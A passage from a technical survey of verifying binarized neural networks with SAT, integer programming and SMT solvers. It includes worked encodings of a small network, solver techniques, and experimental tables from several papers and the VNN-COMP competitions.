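-1 -2 4 0  -1 -3 4 0  -2 -3 4 0  1 2 -4 0  1 3 -4 0  2 3 -4 0
-1 2 5 0  -1 3 5 0  2 3 5 0  1 -2 -5 0  1 -3 -5 0  -2 -3 -5 0
1 -2 6 0  1 3 6 0  -2 3 6 0  -1 2 -6 0  -1 -3 -6 0  2 -3 -6 0
-4 -5 7 0  -4 -6 7 0  -5 -6 7 0  4 5 -7 0  4 6 -7 0  5 6 -7 0
1 0  7 0  2 -3 0  -2 3 0
```

We can refute this formula by hand. The clauses "x1" and "y" make both true, which leaves two cases.

**If x2 is true**, the clause "not-x2 or x3" makes x3 true. Then "not-x2 or not-x3 or not-h2" makes h2 false, and "not-x1 or not-x3 or not-h3" makes h3 false. But y is true, so "h2 or h3 or not-y" has no true literal.

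If x2 is false, the clause "x2 or not-x3" makes x3 false. Then "x2 or x3 or not-h1" makes h1 false, and "not-x1 or x2 or not-h3" makes h3 false. As a result, "h1 or h3 or not-y" fails.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the answer is no, which matches the table of eight inputs. Once x2 had a value, every step was a unit propagation. A solver needs only one guess here, but on larger formulas it repeats the same kind of reasoning millions of times.

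Some solvers accept the count directly, so it need not be encoded as clauses. In the extended format of Yang and colleagues, the line `b 1 2 3 0 2 4 0` replaces the six clauses for h1. It lists the three literals, the threshold 2 and the output variable 4.

### Two inequalities per neuron

Pseudo-Boolean solvers work with linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. Jia and Rinard give a pair of inequalities that expresses a whole neuron without auxiliary variables. If S is the number of true literals and v the output, the pair is equivalent to

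- S ≥ D·v
- S ≤ (D - 1) + (n - D + 1)·v

When v is 1, the first line requires S to be at least D, and the second only says that S is at most n. When v is 0, the first line is empty and the second requires S to be at most D - 1. For h1 in the small network, this gives

- x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2·h1
- x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1 + 2·h1

Kim and Luedtke derive the same two inequalities, multiplied by 2, for integer programming. For a negated input, the sum contains 1 - x in place of x.

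Integer programming has some practical advantages at this stage. A greyscale pixel can be a single integer variable, so it needs no thermometer code. Limits on the largest or total change are also linear. A limit on the Euclidean distance makes the problem quadratic, which many solvers can still handle.

Kim and Luedtke also express the property differently, as the largest possible lead of a rival class over the correct one. A positive lead means the answer is yes, so the solver can stop once it has determined the sign. The usual approach solves a separate problem for each rival, which means nine problems for ten digits. Kim and Luedtke add variables that select the rival, so one problem covers every rival.

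Solvers accept different kinds of constraints. According to Kovásznai and colleagues, the interface of the commercial solver Gurobi does not support strict inequalities or reified constraints. Their encoder therefore rewrites "less than c" as "at most c - 1", which is equivalent for whole numbers, and splits each reified constraint into two implications.

Two lines per neuron are far more compact than a million clauses, but they create other work for integer programming solvers. These solvers usually start with a relaxed problem, in which a variable can take any value between 0 and 1. This problem is much easier, and if it has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise the solver has to split the original problem into cases, for example x2 = 0 and x2 = 1.

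On the small network the relaxed problem fails to settle the question. Set x1 = 1 and x2 = x3 = 0.5:

| Neuron | Sum of its conditions | Allowed output in the relaxed problem | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| y | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |

The highest value of y that satisfies all the inequalities is 1 in the relaxed problem, but 0 when the variables must be whole numbers. This difference is called the integrality gap.

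Splitting on x2 alone does not rule out y = 1. With x2 = x3 = 1, the inequalities still allow h1 = 1 and h2 = h3 = 0.5, which add up to 2 and permit y = 1. The case x2 = x3 = 0 is similar, with h2 = 1 and the other two at 0.5. The solver must also deduce that a 0/1 variable with an upper limit of 0.5 is 0. Unit propagation on the clauses made the same deduction without fractions.

The gap grows with the number of inputs. For 784 inputs and a threshold of 392, the pair becomes S ≥ 392·v and S ≤ 391 + 393·v. Setting v to 0.5 satisfies both for every count from 196 to 587, so the relaxed problem gives almost no information about the neuron. Kim and Luedtke attribute the difficulty of the standard formulation to these large coefficients and add stronger inequalities to address it.

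### Building a circuit first

Cheng and colleagues left the CNF to existing software for checking computer chips. A digital circuit can carry out everything that a BNN neuron computes. Their procedure has these steps:

1. Describe each neuron as a circuit module. All modules have the same structure and differ only in their weights and biases.
2. Wire the modules together as in the network.
3. Build another module for the risk property. It receives the network's inputs and outputs, and its single output bit is 1 if the property holds.
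4. Convert the combined circuit to CNF and ask a SAT solver whether the output bit can be 1.

Chip designers call a circuit like this, whose one output should always be 0, a miter. They commonly use miters to check whether two circuits are equivalent, by feeding both the same inputs and testing whether any output differs. Checking whether two BNNs are equivalent takes the same form.

Converting a circuit to CNF takes one variable per gate and a few clauses that describe what the gate does. For a gate g that computes "a and b", the clauses are "not-g or a", "not-g or b" and "g or not-a or not-b". The team wrote the circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language, and converted it with the open-source tools Yosys and ABC. This avoids having to design a counter in CNF, but it adds work and leaves the form of the clauses up to the tools, and the team planned to generate clauses directly instead.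 They also tried sorting networks in place of counters and saw no benefit in a first evaluation.

### Counting once for several neurons

The direct version of this circuit was too large for the networks that interested Cheng and colleagues, so they made it smaller by sharing counts between neurons. Because weights have only two values, neurons in the same layer often have identical weights on many of their inputs. If two neurons have the same weights on 300 inputs, the circuit can count the agreements on those inputs once and pass the result to both.

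The paper calls this factoring. A factoring consists of a set I of at least two neurons and a set J of inputs on which all of them have the same weights. Its saving is (|I| - 1)·|J|, because all neurons in I but one are spared the count over J. The following example from the paper has three neurons and six inputs, with weights in 0/1 form:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
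| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 agree on inputs 0, 2 and 3, which saves 3. Neurons 2 and 3 agree on inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5, which saves 4. The two factorings overlap because both use neuron 2's weight on input 3, and the circuit can count that input only once for neuron 2.

Finding even the single best factoring is NP-hard. The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem about graphs with two kinds of points, such as people and skills, where lines connect people to the skills they have. The task is to choose a group of people and a group of skills with as many lines between them as possible, such that everyone chosen has every chosen skill. Neurons correspond to people, inputs to skills and connections of weight 1 to lines. The formula for the saving uses |I| - 1 where the graph problem uses the full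 number of people chosen, so the proof adds one neuron connected to every input to make up the difference. Cheng and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time method can come arbitrarily close to the best saving, unless randomized algorithms can solve SAT much faster than expected.

They therefore use a greedy method, which goes through the neurons one by one:

1. Pick a weight of the current neuron that no earlier factoring has used.
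2. Find the other neurons with the same weight on that input.
3. For each of the remaining inputs, see which of these neurons still agree with the current one.
4. Each group found in this way is a candidate for I, and J is the set of inputs on which the whole group agrees. Keep the candidate with the largest saving.
5. Repeat this for the neuron's other unused weights, add the best factoring overall to the list and mark its weights as used.

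In the example, the method first pairs neurons 1 and 2 on inputs 0, 2 and 3, then neurons 2 and 3 on inputs 1, 4 and 5, which are still free. The total saving is 6, the most that two factorings without overlap can achieve here, even though another first choice would have saved more on its own. For large layers, the team divides the weights into blocks and runs the method on each block in parallel. A poor choice of factorings makes the formula larger than necessary but cannot change the answer.

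Cheng and colleagues made the measurements in 2017 on a cloud computer with 18 processor cores and 250 gigabytes of memory, and stopped each run after 90 minutes. All networks had three hidden layers. The property was again that two classes both reach a given score. The times cover only SAT solving, not the search for factorings.

| Network | Neurons per hidden layer | Threshold | Answer | Without sharing | With sharing |
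|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | 18 | yes | 2 min 16 s | 54 s |
| Digits | 100 | 30 | yes | 2 min 20 s | 57 s |
| Digits | 100 | 60 | yes | over 90 min | 10 min 50 s |
| Digits | 100 | 90 | no | 2 min 5 s | 1 min |
| Traffic signs | 500 | 90 | yes | 10 min 28 s | 4 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs | 500 | 150 | yes | 10 min 47 s | 4 min 52 s |
| Traffic signs | 500 | 200 | yes | 10 min 48 s | 4 min 19 s |
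| Traffic signs | 500 | 300 | unknown | over 90 min | over 90 min |
| Traffic signs | 500 | 475 | no | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs | 1,000 | 120 | yes | out of memory | 9 min 41 s |
| Traffic signs | 1,000 | 180 | yes | out of memory | 9 min 44 s |
| Traffic signs | 1,000 | 300 | yes | out of memory | 9 min 28 s |
| Traffic signs | 1,000 | 400 | yes | out of memory | 9 min 35 s |

Sharing more than halved the time in six of the seven cases that both versions solved. It helped most clearly on the largest network, where the plain formula did not fit into memory. The middle network with a threshold of 300 (60% of the maximum score) remained unsolved even with sharing.

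In the seventh case, where the answer at 475 was no, sharing made the solver about 30% slower. The paper doesn't explain why. The slowdown may be chance, since SAT solvers are sensitive to small changes in a formula and the table gives only one time per case. Sharing counts may also shrink the formula without shortening the proof that no solution exists. Of the two cases in the table where the answer was no, sharing made one faster and the other slower, so the experiment doesn't settle whether sharing helps to prove a network safe.

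## Solving the constraints and what the experiments show

Most SAT solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which repeats three steps:

1. Decide: pick a variable that has no value yet and guess one.
2. Propagate: apply unit propagation until nothing new follows.
3. Learn: if some clause has no true literal left, trace this conflict back to the guesses that caused it. Add a clause that forbids this combination of guesses, and undo the latest of them.

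The formula is satisfiable if every variable gets a value without a conflict, and unsatisfiable if a conflict arises that does not depend on any guess.

A solver given the 28 clauses for the small network goes through the same two cases as the refutation by hand. It guesses that x2 is true and reaches the first contradiction. Since that was its only guess, it learns the clause "not-x2". Propagation then leads to the second contradiction, and there is no guess left to undo, so the answer is no.

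Learning matters more on large formulas. Suppose the solver had guessed 50 unrelated variables before x2. It would still learn "not-x2", because the other guesses played no part in the conflict, and this one clause would prevent the same mistake under all 2^50 combinations of their values. Solvers also commonly choose the next guess with a rule called VSIDS, which prefers variables that appeared in recent conflicts.

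### Propagating a neuron without clauses

If the formula encodes each neuron as a counter, the solver has to propagate through the counter one entry at a time. Jia and Rinard replaced the counters with two inference rules that treat the neuron as a unit. One rule infers the output from the inputs, and the other infers inputs from the output. The solver only records how many of each neuron's n literals are true so far and how many are false.

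The table gives the rules for a neuron that needs D true literals. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. The last column applies the rules to h1, which needs two of x1, x2 and x3 to be true.

| Direction | Known so far | Conclusion | Example for h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to output | D literals are true | output is true | x1 and x3 true, so h1 true |
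| Inputs to output | n - D + 1 literals are false | output is false | x2 and x3 false, so h1 false |
| Output to inputs | output true, n - D literals false | all other literals are true | h1 true and x2 false, so x1 and x3 true |
| Output to inputs | output false, D - 1 literals true | all other literals are false | h1 false and x1 true, so x2 and x3 false |

Suppose the solver has set x1 to true, which alone does not determine h1. If the solver then derives from the next layer that h1 is false, the last rule makes x2 and x3 false. But if x2 is already true, h1 has two true literals and a false output, which is a conflict. To learn from it, the solver needs a clause that expresses it, here "not-x1 or not-x2 or h1", which is one of the six clauses that encoded h1 before. The solver starts with none of these clauses and writes out only those it needs to explain a conflict.

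For a neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392, two running totals replace about 307,000 auxiliary variables and 1.2 million clauses. The rules save memory and time but yield the same conclusions as unit propagation on a sequential counter. In principle, counters have an advantage, because a learned clause can use their auxiliary variables to express a condition such as "at least 200 of the first 400 inputs are true", which would otherwise take a huge number of clauses.

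Jia and Rinard built the rules into an existing solver, MiniSat, to make MiniSatCS. They tested it on a digit-recognition network with fully connected layers of 500, 300, 200, 100 and 10 neurons, and report that it ran more than 100 times faster than the unmodified solver. It was also several orders of magnitude faster than the general solver Z3 and the pseudo-Boolean solver RoundingSat. The test network had only 18,000 non-zero weights, about 3% of the possible connections, so the result does not show how well the solver performs on dense networks. Yang and colleagues have since built the same rules into another solver, which can also document its no answers.

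### Splitting the network after its first block

Narodytska and colleagues kept the clauses and changed the search. A network's first block (its first layer, with normalization and sign) affects the rest only through its outputs. Their guided search uses this to split the formula in two:

1. Find an allowed input and the first-block outputs it produces.
2. Check whether these outputs lead to the bad result in the rest of the network. If they do, the input is a witness.
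3. If they do not, find a few of the outputs that are enough to rule out the bad result, and forbid every pattern that contains them.
4. Repeat until a witness turns up or no allowed input is left, in which case the answer is no.

The condition found in step 3 is an interpolant. It contains only variables that the two halves share, it holds for the failed pattern, and it is incompatible with the bad result. Forbidding it excludes many patterns at once instead of just the failed one.

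For the question about the small network, the search could start with the input (+1, +1, +1), which gives h1 = +1, h2 = -1 and h3 = -1. The output y is +1 only when at least two of the three are +1, so h2 and h3 alone make it -1, and the search adds the clause "h2 or h3". The only other allowed input is (+1, -1, -1), which gives h1 = -1, h2 = +1 and h3 = -1. The output is again -1, this time because of h1 and h3, so the search adds "h1 or h3". No allowed input satisfies both clauses, so the answer is no.

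In 2018, Narodytska and colleagues compared this search with a plain SAT solver and integer programming. They trained networks with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons on ordinary MNIST digits, rotated digits and digits on a photographic background. From each set they picked 200 correctly classified images and asked whether changing each pixel by a limited amount could cause a misclassification, with a limit of 300 seconds per question. The solver first tried changing only the half of the pixels that influenced the network most, and then all of them. The table shows how many of the 200 questions each method answered.

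| Images | Largest change per pixel (of 255 levels) | SAT | Integer programming | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 | 130 | 171 |
| MNIST | 3 | 187 | 148 | 181 |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 | 165 | 188 |
| Rotated | 1 | 179 | 125 | 197 |
| Rotated | 3 | 193 | 155 | 198 |
| Rotated | 5 | 196 | 170 | 198 |
| Photo background | 1 | 191 | 143 | 191 |
| Photo background | 3 | 107 | 67 | 119 |
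| Photo background | 5 | 104 | 70 | 116 |

Both SAT methods beat integer programming in every row. Over all 1,800 questions, the guided search answered 87% and the plain solver 85%. The guided search was usually faster. On MNIST at a change of 1, it averaged 34 seconds per answered question, compared with 77 for the plain solver.

Larger changes made the MNIST questions easier but the photo-background questions harder. A larger change allows more witnesses, which helps when the answer is yes. On the photo backgrounds, the plain solver proved 138 of the 200 images robust at a change of 1 but only 20 at a change of 3, while the number of unanswered questions rose from 9 to 93. Many of the images in the unanswered questions were probably either robust or vulnerable to only a few changes, and both cases take a long search.

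### Training networks that are easy to verify

Jia and Rinard obtained their largest speed-ups by changing the network. A weight of 0 removes an input from a neuron's count, so sparse networks produce shorter constraints. The usual method sets every weight below a certain size to 0. In a small convolutional network for recognizing digits, this removed 84% of the weights in the largest layer but only 16% in the first. The first layer applies each filter at many positions, so every remaining weight there appears in many constraints.

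Their alternative, BinMask, gives each weight a second trainable number that determines whether the weight is used. In the same network, it removed between 83% and 92% of the weights in every layer. The overall share of zeros rose only from 81% to 84%, but the average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

For a larger network, training also included a penalty for neurons with high thresholds. If a neuron's output changes once three literals are true, the solver can often determine that output after a few guesses. A threshold at half the inputs makes the output hardest to predict. The table shows the effect of both changes with the same solver.

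| Network and largest change per pixel (brightness 0 to 1) | Training | Average solving time | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST, 0.1 | small weights set to 0 | 756 s | 97.59% |
| Small, MNIST, 0.1 | BinMask | 0.002 s | 97.35% |
| Small, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small weights set to 0 | 0.267 s | 54.78% |
| Small, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | BinMask | 0.003 s | 55.22% |
| Large, MNIST, 0.3 | no threshold penalty | 2,443 s | 98.88% |
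| Large, MNIST, 0.3 | strongest threshold penalty | 0.005 s | 96.26% |
| Large, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | no threshold penalty | 206 s | 53.91% |
| Large, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | strongest threshold penalty | 0.009 s | 35.17% |

Each time is an average over 40 images, with a one-hour limit per image. When some images hit the limit, as in the two MNIST rows with long times, the true average is higher.

BinMask reduced accuracy by almost nothing. The threshold penalty reduced it by 2.6 percentage points on MNIST and almost 19 on CIFAR-10. Jia and Rinard suspect that the penalty favours robustness over plain accuracy, and accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 did rise from 15.32% to 24.69%.

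The experiments used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the network's error, both to test the networks and to train them on altered images. PGD works poorly on BNNs because the sign function is flat almost everywhere and gives no direction to follow, so the training software has to substitute a smoother function. With the standard substitute, the large CIFAR-10 network classified 22.79% of the images correctly under attack, but the exact verifier showed that only 11.13% were robust. The attack alone would therefore have overestimated robustness by about a factor of two. A better substitute raised the verified share to 20.08%, and adding the verifier's witnesses to the training images raised it to 22.55%.

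### Comparison with real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard then compared their BNNs with real-valued networks of the same shape. The small network has convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, followed by fully connected layers of 100 and 10 neurons. The large network has four convolutional and three fully connected layers. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. The times are per image and include building the formula.

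| Images, largest change | Size | BNN: verified / plain accuracy | BNN: time | Real-valued: verified / plain accuracy | Real-valued: time | Real-valued: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 89.29% / 97.44% | 0.016 s | 94.33% / 98.68% | 5.47 s | 0.05% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 91.68% / 97.46% | 0.112 s | 95.6% / 98.95% | 157 s | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 66.42% / 94.31% | 0.015 s | 80.68% / 97.33% | 7.12 s | 1.02% |
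| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 77.59% / 96.36% | 0.118 s | 59.6% / 97.54% | 204 s | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 26.13% / 46.58% | 0.027 s | 45.93% / 61.12% | 66 s | 1.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 30.49% / 47.35% | 0.175 s | 41.4% / 61.41% | 366 s | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 18.93% / 37.75% | 0.033 s | 20.27% / 40.45% | 61 s | 2.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 22.55% / 35.00% | 0.178 s | 19.8% / 42.81% | 422 s | 5.4% |

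Verifying the BNNs was 338 to 2,441 times faster than verifying real-valued networks, and no question reached the 120-second limit. These ratios are approximate because Jia and Rinard took the real-valued figures from an earlier paper by Xiao and others instead of rerunning the experiments. *SART* (2026) reports that a newer integer-programming verifier for real-valued networks takes up to 58% less time than MIPVerify, a leading exact verifier in 2020. This speedup of at most 2.4 times would not close the gap alone, but the ratios from 2020 no longer describe the current state of the field.

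Jia and Rinard call the verified accuracies comparable in most cases, which is generous for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the small real-valued network is almost 20 points ahead. The BNN has the higher verified accuracy in only two rows, both for the large network, and timeouts could explain both. For example, at a change of 0.3 on MNIST, 24.1% of the questions about the real-valued network had no answer, so its true verified accuracy could be anywhere from 59.6% to 83.7%.

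Most of the gain came from changes to the networks rather than from the solver. Even with MiniSatCS, verifying the large MNIST network took over 40 minutes per image until Jia and Rinard lowered its thresholds. The coarse rounding of the input pixels is also part of the network's design, so anyone who has to verify an existing network can use the faster solver but not these changes. Xiao and others had also trained their real-valued networks for easy verification, so the comparison does not favour the BNNs in that respect.

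Short solving times make more complicated questions possible. Jia and Rinard combined the two MNIST networks into a system that rejects an image if they disagree. A witness must then make both networks give the same wrong answer. With changes of up to 0.3, such a witness existed for 17.21% of test images, compared with 33.58% for the small network alone and 22.41% for the large one. The average solving time was 0.003 seconds.

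### Inequalities derived layer by layer

Integer programming did badly in 2018, but Kim and Luedtke have since made it much stronger. They first fix the neurons that can take only one value. Then they search each layer for pairs of neurons where one of the four combinations of values never occurs, and add an inequality that excludes that combination.

The small network shows why testing pairs of hidden values helps. In the relaxed problem, where variables can take fractional values, y could reach 1 even though the correct answer was no. Under the precondition x1 = 1 and x2 = x3, exactly one of the three conditions of h3 is true, so h3 is always 0. If h1 is 1, then x2 and x3 must both be 1, which leaves h2 with one true condition, so h2 is 0. This proves that h1 + h2 ≤ 1. The three hidden values now add up to at most 1, and since y = 1 would require a sum of 2, the relaxed problem limits y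 to 0.5. As y must be a whole number, it is 0, and the solver doesn't have to split any cases.

Each of these tests is a small integer program about one layer, without the large coefficients that make the full problem hard. To save time, the method runs sample inputs through the network. Any combination of values that occurs in a sample is possible, so the method doesn't need to test it.

Kim and Luedtke trained nine networks on MNIST and picked ten images for each, one per digit. They limited the total change in brightness, summed over all pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, so turning four black pixels white is a total change of 4. For each image, they used six steps of binary search to find the largest total change for which a method could prove the image robust within an hour. The table gives the averages.

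| Neurons in hidden layers | One program per wrong class | One program for all classes | With fixed neurons | With fixed neurons and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 200, 100 | 6.15 | 6.48 | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| 300, 200 | 1.60 | 5.45 | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 6.07 | 6.28 | 6.18 | 6.28 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5.55 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 7.35 |
| 300, 200, 100 | 2.95 | 4.30 | 4.43 | 5.45 |
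| 200, 100, 100, 100 | 4.51 | 5.06 | 5.29 | 6.49 |
| 300, 200, 100, 100 | 2.51 | 3.89 | 3.99 | 5.28 |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 0.64 | 2.17 | 2.34 | 3.88 |

Every method reached the same value on the smallest network, which suggests that 7.23 is close to its actual robustness. On the largest network, the values mostly reflect how far each method got in an hour, so a lower value there doesn't mean the network is less robust.

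Merging the wrong classes into one program helped most on wide networks, and pair inequalities helped most on deep ones. The solver answered 376 of 445 questions using the single program without extra inequalities, and 431 with fixed neurons and pair inequalities added. The typical number of cases it examined fell from about 9,200 to 7. The binary search concentrates on difficult distances, so these counts do not measure how often the methods succeed on ordinary questions.

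Kim and Luedtke also tested inequalities for single neurons that Han and Gómez had published in 2021. Together, these inequalities form the tightest possible linear description of one neuron, but with them Kim and Luedtke answered only 370 questions and took longer. The relaxed problem therefore seems to lose most of its information about how neurons depend on each other, as with h1 and h2.

Kim and Luedtke tried two other distance measures on the network with layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons. With a limit on the largest change per pixel, the best method reached an average of 0.032, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels, compared with 0.026 for the plain single program. With a limit on the Euclidean distance, the average rose from 0.051 to 0.312. Jia and Rinard verified images at a per-pixel change of 0.3, almost ten times as large, but they had trained their networks for it. Kim and Luedtke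 used ordinary training and did not run a SAT solver on their networks, so neither experiment shows which method is faster on the same network.

### Networks that are only partly binarized

Some networks combine binarized layers with ordinary real-valued ones, which are hard to encode in SAT. Amir and colleagues therefore extended Marabou, a verifier based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines SAT-style search with arithmetic. Marabou represents each sign function with two variables, one for the sum it takes as input and one for its output. It first finds values that satisfy all the linear conditions, then corrects outputs that do not match the sign of their sum. If this does not lead to a solution, it splits the problem into two cases, one where a particular sum is negative and one where it is not.

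Choosing which neuron to split made the largest difference. Amir and colleagues prefer neurons in early layers whose possible sums extend about equally far on both sides of zero, because the two cases are then similarly difficult and can run in parallel. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, this rule raised the number of answers from 218 to 458 out of 500 on a digit-recognition network with four layers of 50 neurons and two of 10.

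The figure of 458 is less impressive than it looks because half of the questions allowed every pixel to change by 1 or more on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That range includes every possible image, so any test image that the network assigns to a different class is a witness.

Their other, more informative experiment used an XNOR-Net, which combines binarized convolutions with other kinds of layers, to classify clothing in the Fashion-MNIST images. With changes of 0.05 to 0.3 per pixel and a limit of two hours, Marabou solved 203 of 300 questions. The 138 no answers took an average of 9 seconds and the 65 yes answers about 22 minutes. The 97 unsolved questions may include hard cases of both kinds, so these times don't show that a no is easier to reach in general. The network was small and only 71% accurate.

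A plain integer program can also handle partly binarized networks. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, used one on MNIST. It took about 0.2 seconds per image, and no image reached the 120-second limit. The method proved 88.24% of the images robust to a change of 0.1 and 61.78% robust to a change of 0.3. The network first converted pixels to black or white, so a change of 0.1 could not flip most of them. They also tested an aircraft collision-avoidance controller and report that the fastest BNN to verify took about 20 times less time than a real-valued version. However, that BNN violated the safety property, which the real-valued controller satisfied. The BNN that satisfied it was about 7 times faster to verify than the real-valued version.

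### The verification competition and newer kinds of network

Developers of neural network verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. The winner calculates bounds on neuron values, mostly on graphics processors, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

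The competition has a regular and an extended track, but no separate track for BNNs. Participants vote on which problems go into each. MiniSatCS, Marabou and the solver of Yang and colleagues are not among the 13 tools, so the ranking does not show how the winners compare with them.

The 2026 rules also tolerate rounding errors of up to 0.0001 in a network's output. This is of little use for a BNN, because if rounding flips a hidden neuron, any whole-number score that depends on it changes by 2.

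Some newer networks have weights of -1, 0 and +1 but more complicated neurons. The zero weights cause no difficulty, but the neurons' outputs can. If a neuron outputs an 8-bit number, the next neuron's sum is no longer a count of true literals. A thermometer code would make the sum a count again, but it would need 255 variables for each such output, so a method for quantized networks is usually a better choice.

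Spiking networks, whose neurons send pulses over a series of time steps, still have binary outputs. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) translates them into SMT formulas in which each neuron has a separate variable for every time step, so the formula grows with the number of time steps as well as the number of neurons. Allowing weights of 0 only requires changing the expression for each neuron.

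### Results side by side

The table collects the main results. The percentages are not a ranking, because the experiments differ in their networks, training, hardware and questions.

| Source | Network | Property | Method | Time limit | Share decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narodytska and colleagues | MNIST; 200, 100, 100, 100 neurons | each pixel changes by at most 1 level | SAT | 300 s | 90% of 200 |
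| Narodytska and colleagues | same | same | integer programming | 300 s | 65% of 200 |
| Narodytska and colleagues | same | same | guided search | 300 s | 86% of 200 |
| Jia and Rinard | MNIST and CIFAR-10; 4 or 7 layers, trained for easy verification | largest change per pixel, 2/255 to 0.3 | SAT with native counts | 120 s | 100% of test images |
| Kim and Luedtke | MNIST; nine networks, 200 to 1,100 hidden neurons | total change | one integer program | 3,600 s | 84% of 445 |
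| Kim and Luedtke | same | same | same, with fixed neurons and pairs | 3,600 s | 97% of 445 |
| Amir and colleagues | MNIST; four layers of 50 and two of 10 | largest change per pixel, 0.1 to 15 | SMT | 5,000 s | 92% of 500 |
| Amir and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST; small XNOR-Net | largest change per pixel, 0.05 to 0.3 | SMT | 7,200 s | 68% of 300 |
| Lazarus and Kochenderfer | MNIST; size not given | largest change per pixel, 0.1 and 0.3 | integer programming | 120 s | 100% |

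### Choosing a method

Running an attack first usually makes sense, because if it finds a witness, no solver is needed. If it finds none, the choice of solver depends mainly on the property and on how it limits the inputs.

| Question | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Up to two or three flipped bits | run the network on every case |
| One colour over a rectangle | test one colour from each range, after Goyal and Dutta |
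| Larger Hamming distance | SAT with native counts |
| Largest change per pixel | SAT with native counts and a thermometer code |
| Total change of a greyscale image | integer programming with fixed neurons and pairs |
| Euclidean distance for a greyscale image | the same, as a quadratic problem |
| Equivalence, fairness or two high scores | SAT with native counts |
| Some layers have real-valued outputs | SMT or integer programming |

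A limit on the Hamming distance is a limit on a count, so it suits the native counting rules. For inputs with only two values, limits on the total change and the Euclidean distance are equivalent to a limit on the Hamming distance, so SAT works for these too.

A small limit on the change per pixel requires only a few thermometer variables for each pixel. A limit on the total change requires far more, because all of the change could occur in a single pixel. An image of 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels would then need almost 200,000 input variables, and the constraint for every first-layer neuron would have to include them. An integer program needs only one variable per pixel. For a limit on Euclidean distance, each further step of brightness in the same pixel adds more to the squared distance than the one before, so the limit isn't a simple count of steps.

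Layerwise inequalities depend on a narrow set of inputs, such as those around a reference image, where many neurons can take only one value. Equivalence and similar properties often allow every input, so the method has few fixed neurons to use. SAT is also convenient for these properties because they combine several conditions with "and" and "or", as in the question about two networks that must agree on a wrong answer.

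Someone who can still retrain the network should consider doing so before buying more computing time. BinMask is the obvious method to try first because it barely reduced accuracy in the published tests. A threshold penalty is worth trying if solving is still too slow, but it can make the network much less accurate, as it did on CIFAR-10.

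## Checking a yes and checking a no

A solver can return a witness, answer that none exists, or stop without an answer, which leaves the question open. A witness is easy to check, but accepting a no requires trusting the solver unless it also writes a proof.

### Replaying a witness

The way to check a yes is to run the deployed network on the witness. This means the program and weights in actual use, not the encoder's copy of them. The check has three steps:

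1. Turn the solver's true/false values back into an input for the network, for example by adding up the thermometer variables of each pixel.
2. Confirm that this input meets the precondition.
3. Run the network and confirm that it produces the bad output.

If a replay fails, the encoding, the solver or the conversion has an error. The answer is then unknown rather than no, because a different input could still be a witness.

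The annual verification competition did not always require a witness. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) says that the organizers settled disagreements between tools by voting or by discounting a tool that disagreed with all the others, and notes that this tool may have been right. A footnote in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a case where one tool wrongly answered no. Another tool had correctly answered yes but supplied its witness only after the competition, so it received the penalty instead.

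Under the 2026 rules, a tool that claims a violation must prove it. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organizers ignore the output a tool reports and recompute it from the input with a fixed version of the software. They also stopped accepting inputs that only nearly meet the precondition. Such a tolerance changes the question, because one tool could prove the original property while another returned an input that met only the loosened precondition, and both would count as correct. Even so, eight of the 13 tools had at least one wrong answer or missing witness in the regular track. Their totals ranged from one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for an early prototype called Agate.

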